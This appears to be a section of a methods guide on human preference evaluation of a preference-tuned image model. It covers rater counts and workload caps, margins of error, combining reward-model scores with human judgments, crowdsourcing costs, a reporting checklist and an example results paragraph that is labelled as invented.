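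Some prompts need several raters even when prompts are easy to add, because a single vote can't show whether people agree or which prompts the tuned model reliably loses. Instead of judging 5,000 prompts once, the team could judge 4,000 once and 200 five times. If every prompt counts equally, this raises the margin of error only from 1.4 to 1.5 points. The five raters should see the same pair of images, so that the team can measure their agreement.

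The 200 repeated prompts also help with planning the next study. In generalizability theory, researchers estimate each source of error from one study, then use the estimates to project the error of other designs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains this approach for ratings by language models. Suppose votes on the same pair have a variance of 0.16, and the five-vote averages have a variance of 0.122 across prompts. Vote noise accounts for 0.16 / 5 = 0.032 of the 0.122, which leaves 0.09 for the prompts and their images.

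Evidence from other kinds of labelling is mixed. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer in all 15 budget settings it tried, significantly so in 14. But Pandita, Welty and colleagues recommend more raters per item in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). They compared models by how well each reproduced human labels, and several of their measures used the full spread of opinion on each item. Such measures need many votes per item, which an average win rate does not.

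### When a few raters do most of the work

So far the calculation has treated raters as interchangeable. Suppose instead that people's own win rates for the tuned model vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, or a variance of 0.0225. With 5,000 prompts, one judgment each, and R raters who share the work equally, the variance becomes

(0.25 − 0.0225) / 5,000 + 0.0225 / R.

The margin is 1.9 points with 500 raters, 3.2 with 100, and 9.4 with ten. Even if ten people produce 5,000 judgments, the sample still includes only ten raters.

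Uneven workloads have a similar effect. If 10 of 100 raters do half the work, the effective number of raters falls to 36 (one divided by the sum of all raters' squared shares of the work), and the margin rises from 3.2 to 5.1 points. Otani and colleagues limited this problem by asking workers to complete no more than 250 tasks each in their main study and 40 in a pilot. For 5,000 judgments, a cap of 20 requires at least 250 raters.

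An analysis that ignores who gave each vote will miss this error. Pandita and colleagues showed this using safety ratings of 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. They simulated comparisons of two models with 5,000 ratings. One measure had a p-value of 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation, and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across conversations. In a second dataset, groups of people had rated batches of 20 comments. On four of the eight measures, keeping those batches together raised the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

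The team can account for both prompts and raters by calculating the variance of the win rate in three ways: from the averages for each prompt, from the totals for each rater, and as if all judgments were independent. The variance to report is the sum of the first two minus the third.

For the main analysis, the team averages the judgments on each prompt, averages the prompts within each stratum, and weights the strata by 50%, 30% and 20%. The overall choice is the main result, and the answers about fit and defects help to explain it.

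### Combining automatic scores with a smaller human sample

Scoring another thousand prompts with a reward model costs almost nothing, but replacing most of the raters with its scores is risky. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that intervals based on predictions alone missed the true value in every application it tested. It introduced a safer method, which combines automatic scores for all the prompts with human judgments for a random sample of them.

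Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted it to compare two translation systems on the same inputs. For a win rate, their estimator amounts to

estimate = H + λ × (A_rest − A_sample).

H is the average human result on the sample. A_sample is the automatic judge's win rate on the same prompts, and A_rest is its win rate on the prompts that nobody judged. If the judge favours the tuned model everywhere, the bias is in both A terms and cancels. The correction matters only when the sample happens to contain unusually favourable or unfavourable prompts. The constant λ sets how strongly to correct. With L prompts in the sample and U outside it, the best value is

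λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(judge)],

and the variance of the estimate is then

Var(human) / L × [1 − r² × U / (L + U)],

where r is the correlation between the human and automatic results on individual prompts.

In the earlier example, with 3,000 prompts and 300 human judgments that favoured the tuned model 60% of the time, r² is 0.34 and the best λ is 0.56. This λ gives a margin of error of 4.6 points, compared with 5.2 for λ = 1 and 5.5 for the human judgments alone. Matching the 4.6-point margin without the AI judge would take about 430 human judgments. If the judge had instead favoured the tuned model on 73% of the sample and 69% of the other prompts, the estimate would be 60 + 0.56 × (69 − 73) = 57.8%.

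Gao and colleagues show that when the sample is a small part of the whole, the share of human judgments saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the reward model's judgments and the human ones. If two judges each split their choices evenly between the models, r is twice their agreement rate minus one. A reward model that matches single human votes 70% of the time therefore has r = 0.4 and saves about 16% of the judgments.

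Disagreement between raters also limits how many votes a scorer can save. Under the earlier assumption, only 0.09 of the 0.25 variance in a vote comes from differences between prompts and their images, and the rest depends on who is judging. Even a scorer that predicted exactly what share of people would choose each image could therefore reduce the number of single votes needed by at most 0.09 / 0.25 = 36%.

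The estimate is free of bias only under certain conditions:

- The human sample is random, or the team knows each prompt's chance of selection and weights for it.
- The judge is the same for every prompt, and nobody adjusted it using the sample's human labels.
- The team fixes λ in advance. Estimating it from the same sample adds a small bias, which matters mainly when the sample is small.

Choosing prompts as the results come in breaks the first condition. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most such methods assume earlier judgments don't affect which items people label next.

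A simpler method is to use the scores to guide the sampling. The team sorts the prompts by the gap between the two images' scores, divides them into ten bins, and takes a random sample from each bin in proportion to its size. It then averages the human results, weighting each bin by its size. The final average includes only human results, so a bad scorer wastes effort but doesn't bias the result.

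Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested both approaches on text models by hiding human labels they already had. On three preference datasets, the mean squared error was 7–62% higher without the bins. With the bins, the best possible linear correction removed only another 1–5% of the error. The gains overlap, so a small team can use the bins and skip the correction.

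They also tried sending more labels to the bins where the scores implied more uncertainty. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction in error to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores implied almost no uncertainty in the top bin, so its share fell from 25 labels to five, although people rejected 23% of its answers. A reward model could be just as overconfident about images from a generator that has learned to exploit it, so sampling in proportion to bin size is the better default. Ten bins can also be too many for a small sample. With 100 labels on a dataset that already had four groups, five bins per group worked better than ten.

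### What the judgments cost

Otani and colleagues collected 15,000 ratings in 30 hours at five cents a task, or about $10 an hour at the median speed, but that price is out of date. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying at least $12 an hour and sets a minimum of $8. Prolific adds a fee of 33.3% for universities and non-profits, or about 42.9% for companies. At $12 an hour and 25 seconds per pair, a judgment costs about 11 cents for a university and 12 for a company, before any tax on the fee. This is at the low end of the 10 to 70 cents per pair that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports for text comparisons by trained annotators.

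Discarded responses can more than double the price of crowd labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a text-labelling study, crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but used only some of the responses, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

The three plans below assume academic rates, 25 seconds per pair, 15% extra pairs for checks and repeats, and two minutes of instructions per rater. The margins account for differences between raters, using the same standard deviation of 0.15 as above.

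| | Cheap | Middling | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts judged by people | 300 | 1,000 | 4,200 |
| Judgments | 300, one per prompt | 1,400, with 100 prompts judged five times | 5,000, with 200 prompts judged five times |
| Raters | 60 | 140 | 250 |
| Margin on the win rate | ±6.6 points | ±3.8 | ±2.3 |
| True win rate it will usually detect | 59% | 55% | 53% |
| Rater cost | About $70 | About $250 | About $770 |
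| Claim it can support | The tuned model is clearly better or clearly worse on this mix of prompts | These raters' population prefers one model by a moderate lead, with a measure of agreement | The same for a small lead, with a useful result for each kind of prompt |

If the full plan lost as much work as the pronoun study did, it would cost about $1,760. It also needs 33,600 images, which would take about 100 hours to generate on one machine at the 11 seconds per image that Ku and colleagues list for Stable Diffusion XL. Most small teams, though, will have more trouble finding 4,200 suitable prompts. A team with only 1,000 prompts can still use the 5,000 judgments, with a different image pair for each vote, but its claim about customers' requests will be less precise.

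If the prompts follow the real shares, the full plan's margins are about 2.8 points for flyers, 3.2 for product photos and 3.7 for logos. Using 1,400 prompts of each kind would make the result for logos more precise. The overall result would be slightly less precise, because the part of its variance that comes from prompts and votes would grow by 14%.

### A reporting checklist

Otani and colleagues published a template for reporting human studies. It covers the number of captions and raters, the questions asked, raters' pay and entry requirements, the interface, and agreement between raters. The checklist below adds the items needed to evaluate a preference-tuned model.

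- Claim: the exact sentence, the smallest lead that matters, and the date the team fixed them.
- Models: versions, tuning data and rewards, and how the team chose the checkpoint.
- Settings: guidance scale, sampling steps and resolution for each model, and how the team chose them.
- Prompts: source, dates, filters and how many prompts each removed, strata and weights, and overlap with the training data.
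- Images: seeds per prompt, whether the models shared them, retries and failures.
- Automatic scorers: versions, any role in tuning, and results from all of them.
- Raters: who they were, recruitment, screening, exclusions, pay, number, and the largest share of work by one person.
- Task: exact questions and instructions, tie option, what raters could know about the models, and balance of sides.
- Counts: wins, losses and ties, and the number of judgments per prompt.
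- Main result: the win rate with ties as half wins, the margin allowing for prompts and raters, and the result for each stratum.
- Agreement: raw agreement, alpha and how the analyst coded the answers, and consistency on repeated pairs.
- Other analyses: every other comparison the team ran, labelled as exploratory.
- Files: the prompts, the images, and one row per judgment with an anonymous rater code, the prompt, both seeds, the side of each image, the answer and the time taken.

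The last item lets others recalculate the result with different weights or a different treatment of ties. Customers' prompts can contain names and business details, so the team needs permission to publish them or must release the judgments without the prompt text.

### An example results paragraph

This paragraph is invented, but it follows the checklist and uses the full plan.

Small-business owners preferred the tuned model's image to the base model's in 54.9% of comparisons, counting ties as half wins (95% interval 52.6% to 57.2%, allowing for variation between prompts and between raters). They chose the tuned image in 45.4% of comparisons, the base image in 35.6%, and neither in 19.0%. The 250 raters, recruited through Prolific, made 5,000 blind judgments, at most 20 each, on 4,200 English requests that customers sent in September 2026. The tuned model's win rate was 58% on flyers (±2.8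 points), 57% on product photos (±3.2) and 44% on logos (±3.7). Before the study, the team had set 55% as the lowest overall win rate that would justify a switch, and the true rate could be above or below that. On the 200 prompts with five raters, pairs of raters agreed 52% of the time (alpha 0.25, with answers coded as left, right or tie). HPSv3, which was not used for tuning or checkpoint selection, scored the tuned image higher on 61% of prompts. Each model ran at the guidance scale that did best on 100 separate prompts. The team plans to keep the base model for logos and has published every judgment, with customers' names removed from the prompts.
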